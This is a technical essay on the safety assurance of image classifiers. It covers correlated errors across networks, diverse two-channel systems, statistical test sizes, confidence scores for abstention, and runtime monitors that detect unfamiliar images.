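The classic test of independence used programs written by people. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

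The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than 1 case in 1,000. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults were ordinary oversights. A program could check whether three points lie on a straight line by computing the angle between them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Shared teaching does not explain the shared faults, since all those found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

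Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. Proponents of multi-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics' statements about it were inaccurate. Littlewood and colleagues report that redundancy still helped on average, with voting systems made of three of Knight and Leveson's programs about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some of these trios were less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average is a poor predictor of a particular system's reliability.

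### How often vision networks fail on the same images

Neural networks can share errors for more reasons than programmers can, because many are trained on the same images and labels and even start from the same pretrained weights. A common measure of this overlap is error consistency, which *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) analyses. It takes the share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected by chance from their accuracies, and divides by the largest value this difference could take. The result is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors on exactly the same images. The pair in the earlier table would have an error consistency of 0.31.

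Error consistency can make two classifiers look more diverse than they are, because it cannot be high when their accuracies are very different. If one network is right on 99% of images and another on 90%, and the weaker one fails on every image the stronger one gets wrong, their error consistency is only 0.17. Yet in a two-class comparator, the weaker network would catch none of the stronger one's errors. A more useful figure for a safety case is the share of one channel's errors on which the other is also wrong, which is 100% for the stronger network's errors in this example.

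*Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' correctness on individual questions averaged 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested smaller image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that networks with similar designs tended to make similar errors.

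Classifiers with more varied designs can still fail on the same inputs. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers to identify crops and other ground cover from an aerial image with 204 colour bands. The designs ranged from a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, to several kinds of neural network. All ten classifiers misclassified the same 1,156 of the 39,191 test pixels in each of five training runs. If their errors were independent, fewer than one pixel per run would be expected to fool all ten, even if each classifier were wrong on a third of the pixels.

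Their wrong answers also matched. In one run, 83% of the predictions on pixels that every classifier missed mistook one particular class for another. A comparator would pass nearly all of these errors. Faghih and colleagues attribute the confusion to the two classes' similar spectra. If so, a different kind of sensor might help, but an eleventh design using the same 204 bands probably would not.

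*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and found that more accurate models did so more often. If image classifiers behave the same way, more accurate networks would make fewer errors, but a comparator would catch a smaller share of them.

People can misclassify the same images that networks do. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained networks of five designs on photographs of skin lesions and found that all five misclassified the same images much more often than chance would explain. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years of experience, then examined 190 of these difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.61 between the dermatologists'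 diagnoses and the dataset's labels on the easier images and 0.08 on the difficult ones.

Cino and colleagues name poor image quality as a primary cause, but the dermatologists found only 18 of the 270 images too blurred or poor to diagnose easily. Many of the rest may be truly ambiguous, and some may have wrong labels. Whatever the cause, a hospital should not count a dermatologist who sees only the same photograph as an independent second channel.

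*LAION-C* (2025) tested people and vision models on deliberately unfamiliar images and found an error consistency between them of 0.15 to 0.45. If those values also held for a person and a network that each made errors on 1% of ordinary images, both would be wrong on 0.16% to 0.46% of the images, which is 16 to 46 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. This conversion is rough because the measurements come from much harder images.

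### A second channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the covariance by pairing a complex channel, A, with a much simpler channel, B. They call B "possibly perfect" because it is so simple that it may have no faults and so never fail, however long it is used. One of their examples is the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where a computer system with about 100,000 lines of code and a simpler hard-wired system can each shut down the reactor.

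In reliability theory, a demand is an occasion on which a system must respond. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect.

1. The whole system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would respond correctly.
2. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design and is the same on every demand. It therefore gives no information about whether the current demand is one on which A fails.
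3. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most pA × pB.

pA and pB can be multiplied because pB describes B's design and does not vary with the difficulty of the demand. Assessors still have to allow for causes that defeat both channels at once, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement, so Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C. If C is 1 in 100,000, pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Half of this comes from C, so making A ten times as reliable would reduce the total only to 1.1 in 100,000.

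A simple second channel is useless if the rest of the system discards its output, as happened in a case Littlewood and Rushby describe. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A faulty computer could not transmit its commands to the pumps. A separate, simpler unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. A second channel that can stop an operation by itself adds its own false alarms to those of the first, so designers are reluctant to give it that power.

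This argument is hard to apply to image classifiers. Goodloe notes that a monitor can check whether an aircraft has left a permitted area, but not whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. An ODD check may well be perfect at testing position and bank angle, but it would let through a false "runway clear" inside the permitted conditions. Littlewood and Rushby's bound applies only if a perfect B would prevent every dangerous error that A can make.

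Rushby's *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* proposes monitors that check the safety of the outcome. In a car, for example, a monitor would look for anything in the vehicle's path, regardless of the lane-keeping network's output. Rushby asserts that such monitors would "surely" have prevented three fatal crashes, but gives no test results, and says that false alarms are a danger as well as a nuisance. On a runway, a radar that detects any large object might serve as such a monitor, because it would not have to identify the object. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the theory to a "quasi-perfect" channel, one whose faults, if any, very rarely cause failures.

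### How many error-free images a claim needs

Since theory alone cannot supply the joint failure rate of two networks, engineers have to test the complete system. Suppose that it answers n independent images, chosen as they would occur in use, and makes no errors. If its true error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

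For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing a perfect score. This result, called the rule of three, is the zero-error case of the bound used earlier to choose a threshold. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Error rate to be supported | Error-free images for 95% confidence | Error-free images for 99% confidence |
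|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Only the images that the system answers count towards these numbers. With all its monitors on, the runway detector answers 59% of images, so engineers would need about 51,000 images to get 30,000 answers. Even with no errors, the 2,212 images used to test that detector could not have supported a claimed failure probability below about 0.14%.

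A single error raises the number of answered images needed to demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 30,000 to about 47,000. If engineers retrain the network to correct that error, they should start the test again from zero. Littlewood and colleagues recommend this for any repaired program, because a repair may introduce new faults. Restarting is even more important for neural networks, since retraining can change every weight and therefore the answers to images unrelated to the original error.

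Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing feasible for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. Engineers have tested the Sizewell computer system this way. However, demands on a reactor protection system come months apart, whereas a camera produces many nearly identical images a second.

### What counts as an independent image

As with calibration images, frames from the same landing are not independent test cases. Suppose a classifier makes no errors in 30 landings, each lasting 100 seconds and recorded at ten frames a second. If errors tend to affect whole landings, the test has only 30 independent results, and by the rule of three the share of landings with an error could still be about 10%. Treating all 30,000 frames as independent would make the test seem to support an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

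A standard correction from survey statistics covers cases in between by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per landing and ρ is the correlation between errors on frames of the same landing. With 1,000 frames per landing and a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 300 independent ones, which support an error rate of about 1%.

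Counting whole events is simpler. Littlewood and colleagues treat everything that happens during one demand as a single test case, so one landing is one case. Knight and Leveson made a similar point about radar, where most successive scans are identical. They treated each of their million cases as a separate unusual event and estimated that, if one such event occurred every ten minutes, the cases represented about 20 years of use.

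Test images also need to be independent of the training images. Faghih and colleagues found that when they assigned pixels to training and testing at random, 48% of the test pixels were next to a training pixel. After they separated the two groups, every classifier's score fell, by an average of 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also cite a finding that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100 duplicate a training image. The selective-risk experiments described earlier used both collections, and such duplicates could make a network look more accurate than it is.

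### Separate samples for separate conditions

An error-free test of 30,000 independent images supports an overall error rate of 1 in 10,000 only for the mix of conditions in the sample. If 2% of the images show fog, only 600 of them test the system in fog, and by the rule of three, the error rate in fog could be as high as 0.5%. If the system is then used at an airport where 20% of approaches are foggy, errors in fog alone could raise the overall rate to 1 in 1,000.

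Littlewood and colleagues insist that a reliability figure belongs to a product in a particular environment. To support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 in every condition, engineers need 30,000 answered images from each. Four kinds of light, three kinds of weather and five ranges of distance make 60 combinations, which require 1.8 million images. Engineers can reduce this number by restricting the operational design domain (ODD) or by accepting weaker claims for rare conditions. They can also assume that some conditions are equally difficult, but then they need evidence for this.

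### Wrong labels and simulated images

The rule of three also assumes that every test label is correct. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 labels is wrong. A perfect classifier tested on 30,000 images would appear to make 30 errors, and the test could show only that its error rate is below about 0.14%. Engineers usually respond by re-examining the images on which the classifier and the label disagree. This removes false errors, but it misses images on which the classifier repeats the label's mistake. If the classifier repeats ten such mistakes and makes no other errors, the reviewed test shows no errors and the rule of three gives a limit of 1 in 10,000, but the true error rate is 1 in 3,000.

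A network is especially likely to repeat the labellers' mistakes if the same people labelled its training data. The skin-lesion results suggest that labels are least certain on images that are also hard for networks. Knight and Leveson faced the same problem with their reference program, because a fault shared by all 28 programs would have gone unnoticed. They rightly observed that such a fault could only have strengthened their conclusion that failures coincide. In a safety case, however, unnoticed errors make a system look safer than it is.

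Simulation is better for finding errors than for showing that they are rare. Engineers can produce millions of simulated images and avoid most labelling errors, because the simulator draws each image from a known scene. But the measured error rate applies only to simulated images, and someone has to judge how well these represent real ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits an effect, such as the glare of a wet runway, that would make the network fail on 1% of real images. This possibility adds 1 in 10,000 to the expected error rate, and testing on more simulated images cannot reduce it. Littlewood and Rushby require assessors to include any doubt about the test cases or the correct answers in their estimate of failure probability.

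### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Rushby estimates that about 100,000 hours of testing is feasible, and that all aircraft of one type together fly about a billion hours over their operating life.

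Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish such low failure rates for either single or redundant software. Multiplying the modest, measurable failure rates of two channels may give one in a billion, but the result is valid only if the channels fail independently. Checking independence at that level would require observing joint failures that happen about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli also reject simply assuming independence, because the arguments for it are too weak. The evidence from programs and vision networks supports their view.

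Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by calculating how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. If an assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 100,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 100,000 is one half, and the chance of another billion is about 1 in 10,000.

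### Conservative Bayesian inference

Aircraft software does enter service, and most of it has an excellent record, so confidence must come from something other than testing. Rushby's explanation is that close examination of the design gives assessors grounds to believe, before any operation, that the software probably has no dangerous faults. If f is the probability that it is fault-free and q is its failure probability per demand if it is not, the chance of surviving n demands is

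f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ

This chance never falls below f, however large n becomes. An assessor who is 90% sure that the software is fault-free can therefore be at least 90% sure that it will survive its whole operating life. That is not enough by itself, because one in ten such systems might still be faulty, so operating experience has to provide the remaining confidence.

Nobody knows q. Researchers at City University in London, including Strigini, Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo and Xingyu Zhao, solved this problem by using the least favourable distribution of q. If q is very high, the fault would already have caused a failure, and if it is very low, the fault hardly matters, so the worst case lies in between. With f at 0.9, after r demands without a failure, the chance of surviving another r is at least 97%, compared with about 50% for an assessor with no prior confidence. For the next 9r demands,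 the lower bound is about 93%.

Rushby notes that these guarantees suit a gradual introduction. A new aircraft type starts with a small fleet, so flight tests need to justify only the first few months of operation. Experience from those months then justifies a longer period with more aircraft, and the operator can ground the fleet if a fault appears.

The method is a good answer to Butler and Finelli for conventional software, but it offers little for a neural network alone. An image classifier known to misclassify 1% of its test images has no chance of being fault-free. An assessor could count only dangerous errors, but Rushby points out that machine learning still lacks the requirements and readable design that would justify a high value of f. With f at 0.1, the guaranteed chance of repeating a clean record falls to 48%, slightly worse than the 50% for an assessor who starts with no prior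 confidence.

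## Benchmark experiments on confidence scores and abstention

A poor confidence score lowers the coverage a system can reach at a given risk target, so engineers have to choose the score carefully. Most of the evidence for that choice comes from benchmarks. Researchers run a trained network on a public set of labelled images, rank its answers by each candidate score, and check how far down the ranking the errors fall.

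### Scores that rank answers by likely error

The confidence scores that take the least computation use only the raw class scores that the network already computes. Cattelan and Silva (2024) study these confidence scores in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* because an engineer can swap one for another without retraining the network. The table gives four of them for an image with raw class scores of 2, 1 and 0, and for an image with raw class scores that are all 10 higher.

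| Score | Calculation | Raw scores 2, 1, 0 | Raw scores 12, 11, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Largest softmax value | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Margin | Largest softmax value minus the second largest | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Entropy | −Σ p ln p over the softmax values p | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Energy (sign reversed) | ln Σ exp(raw score) | 2.41 | 12.41 |

Entropy measures how evenly the softmax values are spread, so a high value indicates an uncertain prediction. With three classes, it ranges from 0 to 1.10. With only two classes, the maximum softmax probability, the margin and the entropy always rank images in the same order, because all three depend only on the larger probability. Energy differs because it keeps the overall size of the raw scores, which the softmax function discards.

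An ensemble takes more computation because engineers train several networks from different random starting weights, run all of them on each image and average their softmax values. If the two networks in a two-network ensemble give 0.95 to different classes, neither class averages more than 0.5, so the image falls to the bottom of the ranking even though either network alone would have put it near the top.

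Some classifiers are trained to abstain. SelectiveNet adds a second output trained to indicate when to abstain, while Deep Gamblers adds an "abstain" class to the ordinary ones. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) argues that these designs do well mainly because their training produces a better classifier. Results improved when the learned rejection output was ignored and inputs were rejected using the classifier's own scores.

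### The risk–coverage curve

To compare scores, researchers sort the test images from most to least confident and compute the selective risk after each one. Plotting that risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, whose average height is the area under the curve (AURC). A lower AURC is better. Here is the calculation for a network that gets three of five images right.

| Images answered | Confidence of the last one | Right? | Selective risk | Selective risk if both errors ranked last |
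|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | No | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.70 | Yes | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0.60 | No | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Average (AURC) | | | 0.197 | 0.130 |

Even a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.130 here, because the network makes two errors and full coverage includes both. Suppose a second network makes only one error and ranks it third. Its AURC is 0.157, which looks better than the first network's 0.197. But a perfect ranking of its answers would score 0.040, so its AURC is 0.117 above the best possible, compared with 0.067 for the first network. The second network is therefore more accurate, but its confidence score is worse at ranking its answers.

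Researchers therefore often subtract the ideal value and report the excess AURC. This only partly removes the effect of the error rate. A random ranking still has an excess of about 0.07 when 7% of answers are wrong and about 0.25 when 30% are wrong, so excess AURC is safest for comparing confidence scores on the same network and images.

Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. The first network scores 0.83 and the second 0.5.

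AURC also gives heavy weight to errors at the top of the ranking. With five images, an error in first place adds 0.457 to AURC and an error in last place adds 0.040. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that AURC does not combine the risks at individual operating points into a meaningful total. It proposes AUGRC instead, which averages the residual hazard, or the share of all images that the system answers wrongly, across operating points. Under AUGRC, an error in first place counts five times as much as one in last place, compared with about eleven times under AURC.

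### Splitting the gap into causes

Rabanser and Papernot define the selective classification gap as the difference between ideal and actual accuracy at a given coverage. If a network is right on a share a of all images, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is 1 as long as c is no more than a, and a/c beyond that. The average gap over all coverages is the excess AURC. Their theorem uses the causes listed earlier to put an upper limit on the gap:

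gap ≤ ambiguity of the images + limits of the network + ranking error + sampling error + other causes

The last term includes imperfect training and distribution shift. The published term for the network's limits mistakenly compares the network's chance of being right with the probability of one particular class, instead of with the best chance any classifier could have. Suppose every image has a 30% chance of belonging to class 1 and the network always answers "class 1". At 30% coverage the gap is 0.7, but the published formula allows at most 0.3. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, because they measure the gap directly.

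In those experiments, Rabanser and Papernot varied one cause at a time and averaged the results over five training runs. To study ambiguity, they used photographs that human labellers had disagreed on, and found larger gaps on the images with the most disagreement. To study limited network capacity, they trained three networks of increasing capacity on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars, and found that the gap shrank as capacity grew.

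The ranking experiment compared four scores on each of the three networks. The first was the plain maximum softmax probability. The second applied temperature scaling, the most widely used calibration method, which divides all the raw class scores by one constant before the softmax step. The third came from self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain images during training, and the fourth came from an ensemble of five networks. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives the CIFAR-100 figures below. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence.

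| Score | Small network: gap / calibration error | ResNet-18: gap / calibration error | WideResNet-50: gap / calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

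On the small network, temperature scaling removed about 94% of the calibration error but left the gap almost unchanged. The ensemble cut the gap by 16% to 24%, using five times the computation. Moving from the small network to ResNet-18 reduced the gap more than any change of confidence score did, although part of that reduction came from the larger network making fewer errors.

### Why rescaling cannot repair a bad ranking

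In the five-image example, the wrong answer at 0.90 ranks above the right answer at 0.70. A calibration method might lower these scores to 0.75 and 0.60, which could be much closer to the true chances of being correct. But any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the wrong answer in third place, so the system still makes the same error at 60% coverage.

Temperature scaling can slightly change the order of images ranked by confidence when there are three or more classes. For example, an image with raw class scores of 1, 0 and 0 has a maximum softmax probability of 0.58, and one with scores of 3, 2.9 and 0 has 0.51. Dividing the raw scores by 3 changes these probabilities to 0.41 and 0.43, so the second image then ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot show that such swaps need an unusual pattern of raw scores, which fits the tiny changes in the table.

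Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning gives every confidence score within a range the same value, so the system can no longer rank those images and has to choose among them at random. Rabanser's thesis recommends a form of binning to improve the ranking, but the paper with Papernot advises against it. The paper's advice is sounder, at least for coarse bins.

A better ranking needs information that the final confidence leaves out. Rabanser and Papernot tested whether such information exists by training a small second network to predict errors from the classifier's internal features, which are the values in the layer just before its output. On CIFAR-10, the second network predicted errors barely better than the classifier's own confidence did. On CIFAR-100, it did substantially better than plain or temperature-scaled confidence, but not better than the ensemble.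 An engineer could run the same test on a deployed classifier to see whether a better score is worth looking for.

### Tumour images from another hospital

Rabanser and Papernot also measured the gap on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital than its training images. The accuracy–coverage curve fell further below the ideal at the new hospital, so abstaining no longer separated the easy images from the hard ones. The same happened on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion, and the gap widened as the corruption worsened.

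Some of the widening would occur even if the ranking stayed equally good, because the excess grows with the number of errors. A hospital that kept its old threshold would still get more errors among the answered images and could not count on rejection to remove them. Camelyon17 is evidence that this can happen, but it involves only one change of hospital, so it is a poor guide to how large the loss would be at another.

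### ShiftGuard: confidence against feature distance

If internal features contain extra information, one way to use it is to measure how far an image's features lie from those typical of its predicted class. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested this on a ResNet-18 that correctly classified 92.92% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Gogulapati averaged the features of correctly classified images in each class to find its centre, then scored each test image by its distance from the centre of its predicted class. Logistic regression combined this distance with the maximum softmax probability and entropy.

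Gogulapati also chose thresholds with a guaranteed 5% limit on selective risk, using the kind of bound described earlier, corrected for 315 candidate rules.

| Score | AUROC | AURC | Errors in the 5,000 most trusted answers | Coverage at the 5% limit, 250 calibration images | Coverage at the 5% limit, 1,000 calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.923 | 0.0086 | 8 | 70.8% | 84.8% |
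| Entropy | 0.923 | 0.0086 | 8 | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Probability and entropy | 0.924 | 0.0086 | 8 | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 0.0185 | 48 | None | 62.0% |
| All three combined | 0.881 | 0.0136 | 34 | None | 80.6% |

Adding distance made the ranking worse, mostly among the most trusted answers. At 90% coverage the difference had almost disappeared, with 286 errors for the three-part score and 281 for entropy. With only 250 calibration images, neither score that used distance could meet the 5% limit at any threshold, so the system would have had to reject every image.

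About 0.0026 of each AURC is unavoidable at this network's error rate. Subtracting it leaves an excess of about 0.0060 for entropy and 0.0110 for the three-part score.

Gogulapati suggests that the method of combination is partly to blame, since logistic regression chooses weights to predict the probability of an error well, not to rank the images well. The figures fit that explanation, as the three-part score had a lower calibration error than the combination of probability and entropy (0.019 against 0.026) but ranked errors worse.

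The experiment used one training run, one collection and a very simple distance measure, so it does not rule out better uses of internal features. Despite the name, it included no shifted images.

### The canary method for confident errors

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, suggest that feature distances usually add so little because the network's last layer already uses the directions in feature space that separate the classes. A distance along those directions mostly repeats information already in the confidence score. Their method, CANARY, measures distance only along the remaining directions.

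1. Take the training images that the network classifies correctly, find the 512 directions in which their features vary most, and discard those directions.
2. In the remaining directions, measure the distance from the new image to its 100th-nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance and the maximum softmax probability into percentiles, relative to correctly classified validation images.
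4. Add the logarithms of the two percentiles, giving the confidence a weight tuned on unaltered validation images. The weights ranged from 0.70 to 0.95.

Shin and Kim tested the method on five networks and 77 sets of shifted images. Seventy-five of the sets came from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five severities to ImageNet photographs. The other two were ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that networks often misclassify, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic and other renditions of objects. The table gives the excess AURC for three of the networks, averaged over the 77 sets.

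| Network | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Nearest-neighbour distance in the full feature space | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0582 | 0.0976 | 0.2705 | 0.0578 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.0614 | 0.1124 | 0.2471 | 0.0569 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.0875 | 0.1824 | 0.1938 | 0.0780 |

CANARY matched or beat the maximum softmax probability in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and image set, and the three losses were negligible. It helped most where the network's confidence was least reliable. Energy did much worse than the maximum softmax probability on all three networks. Energy and most feature distances are designed to detect unfamiliar images, and a score that does this well can be poor at ranking errors.

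The improvement is smaller than the count of 382 suggests. The excess fell by less than 1% on ViT-B/16 and by 11% on EfficientNet-B4. The average residual hazard on EfficientNet-B4, measured by AUGRC, fell from 15.5% to 15.3% of images. The 385 results are also far from independent, because the ImageNet-C sets are altered copies of the same photographs. The method is still worth trying, because it rarely does harm and adds about 50 microseconds per image.

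Shin and Kim acknowledge a kind of confident error that CANARY cannot detect. If an image's features are typical of the wrong class in every direction, both the confidence and the distance will look normal. Reweighting the two would not help, so a designer would need another source of information, such as a different sensor.

### When the mix of images changes

A benchmark such as ImageNet-C contains corruptions in fixed proportions that no camera's images will match. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) asked whether the better of two scores stays better when the proportions change, assuming that the images within each corruption type stay the same.

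A score can have a higher AUROC than another on every corruption type separately and still have a lower one on a mix, because AUROC on the mix also compares right answers under one corruption with errors under another. In one of their constructed examples, score A ranks perfectly within each of three conditions but gives every image in one condition a higher confidence than every image in the next. A right answer in fog then ranks below an error in clear weather. Score B has an AUROC of 0.71 on any mix.

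| Images in use | AUROC of score A | AUROC of score B |
|---|---|---|
| One condition only | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Equal mix of two conditions | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Equal mix of three conditions | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Score A also performs better on every unequal mix of two conditions, so a tester who checked each condition alone and every pair would still miss the reversal.

Movahhedrad and colleagues compared four confidence scores for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. They grouped the corruptions into four families and found that, in 15 of 18 comparisons, one score won in every family on the first half of the data. They proved on the held-out half that all 15 winners kept their lead under every possible mix of the families. When they treated the 15 corruption types separately, 14 comparisons had a consistent winner. They confirmed ten of these, could not settle three, and found a mix that reversed the remaining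 one by at least 0.05 in AUROC.

Most rankings of scores therefore remained valid, which supports using benchmarks to choose a score. But the proofs apply only to the held-out images and to mixtures of known corruptions. A type of glare that ImageNet-C lacks could still reverse any of the comparisons.

Movahhedrad and colleagues also show that, if each score has the same distribution in every condition, a score that outperforms another in each condition also outperforms it on any mix of conditions. An engineer could adjust the scores to make their distributions match across conditions, but a single threshold would then reject the same share of images in fog as in clear weather. That would be unsuitable for a landing aid if fog makes errors more likely.

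### From a ranking to an error rate

Abstention can raise average accuracy while harming some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* found on five image and text datasets that abstaining more often widened existing accuracy gaps between groups and lowered accuracy for some. This happens when a network relies on a misleading cue. If it has learned to associate water with waterbirds, it may be confidently wrong about land birds photographed over water, and raising the confidence threshold then removes correct answers from that group before the errors. The researchers' account for the Stanford AI Lab includes a test on chest X-rays, so the concern extends to medical images.

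AURC and AUROC average over every possible threshold, but a deployed system uses only one. A score with the better average can be worse at that threshold, and neither average measures how many wrong answers the system will give. The error counts in ShiftGuard are closer to what an operator needs, but they are too small to give a precise rate. Eight errors in 5,000 answers is 0.16%, and by the bound used earlier the true rate could be as high as about 0.29%. These figures apply only to small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

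Benchmarks are mainly useful for ruling methods out. The evidence is against using energy as an error score and against expecting temperature scaling to improve abstention. It supports starting with the maximum softmax probability, and using an ensemble if the computer can run one fast enough. The error rate of a particular landing aid still has to come from tests on the approaches where it will be used.

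## Experiments on monitors that detect unfamiliar images and drifting data

A system in use must detect when its images no longer resemble those in the tests. Some runtime monitors check each image as it arrives and can reject it immediately. Others compare recent batches of images with older ones to find slow changes, such as a lens getting dirty. In experiments, both kinds often detect change well, but a change in the images is a weak sign that the classifier is wrong.

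### Three targets for a monitor

A monitor can look for conditions outside the ODD, for images unlike the training data, or for images that a particular network gets wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a European car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training set may hold too few examples of it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings engineers chose.

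A network's model scope is the set of images it classifies correctly. Retraining changes the model scope, even if the ODD and the training images stay the same. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that the training set often contains images outside the model scope, since few classifiers get all their training images right.

### How the monitors work

Besides the distance and roll limits mentioned earlier, the ODD monitor of Dario and colleagues has limits on descent path (2.2 to 3.8 degrees), sideways angle (at most 4 degrees), pitch and yaw. It rejects an image if any reading is outside its range. The written ODD also required clear daylight and a fully visible runway, but the dataset has no weather records, so the monitor checked only position and attitude.

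The image monitor adapts a design from the German Aerospace Center. Torens, Jünger and colleagues tested that design in flight (*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, 2025).

1. For each training image, compute four numbers between 0 and 1. Brightness is the average grey level, and saturation is the average strength of the colours. Entropy is 0 if every pixel has the same grey level and 1 if the pixels spread evenly over all 256 levels. The edge value is the share of pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours.
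2. Fit a smooth curve to the training values of each property.
3. Use the curve to set limits that exclude the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%.
4. In use, compute the same four numbers for each new image and reject it if any of them is outside its limits.

These limits treat each property separately, so they can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. Torens and colleagues also used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the training average, taking into account how much each property varies and how the properties correlate.

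A box monitor examines the network's internal features. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build one as follows.

1. Run the trained network on its training images and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, record the values of the neurons in a layer near the output.
3. Group similar records and find the lowest and highest value of each neuron in each group. These ranges define a box.
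4. In use, reject an image if its neuron values fall outside every box for the predicted class.

In a small example with two neurons, the training images of one class gave values from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. These two ranges form a box, and the monitor accepts any image whose values fall inside it. A new image with values of 0.03 and 0.35 would pass, but one with 0.03 and 0.45 would not. An image with values of 0.04 and 0.39 would also pass, although no training image had that combination. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that a single box can admit unfamiliar images in this way. Dividing each class into several smaller boxes reduces the problem.

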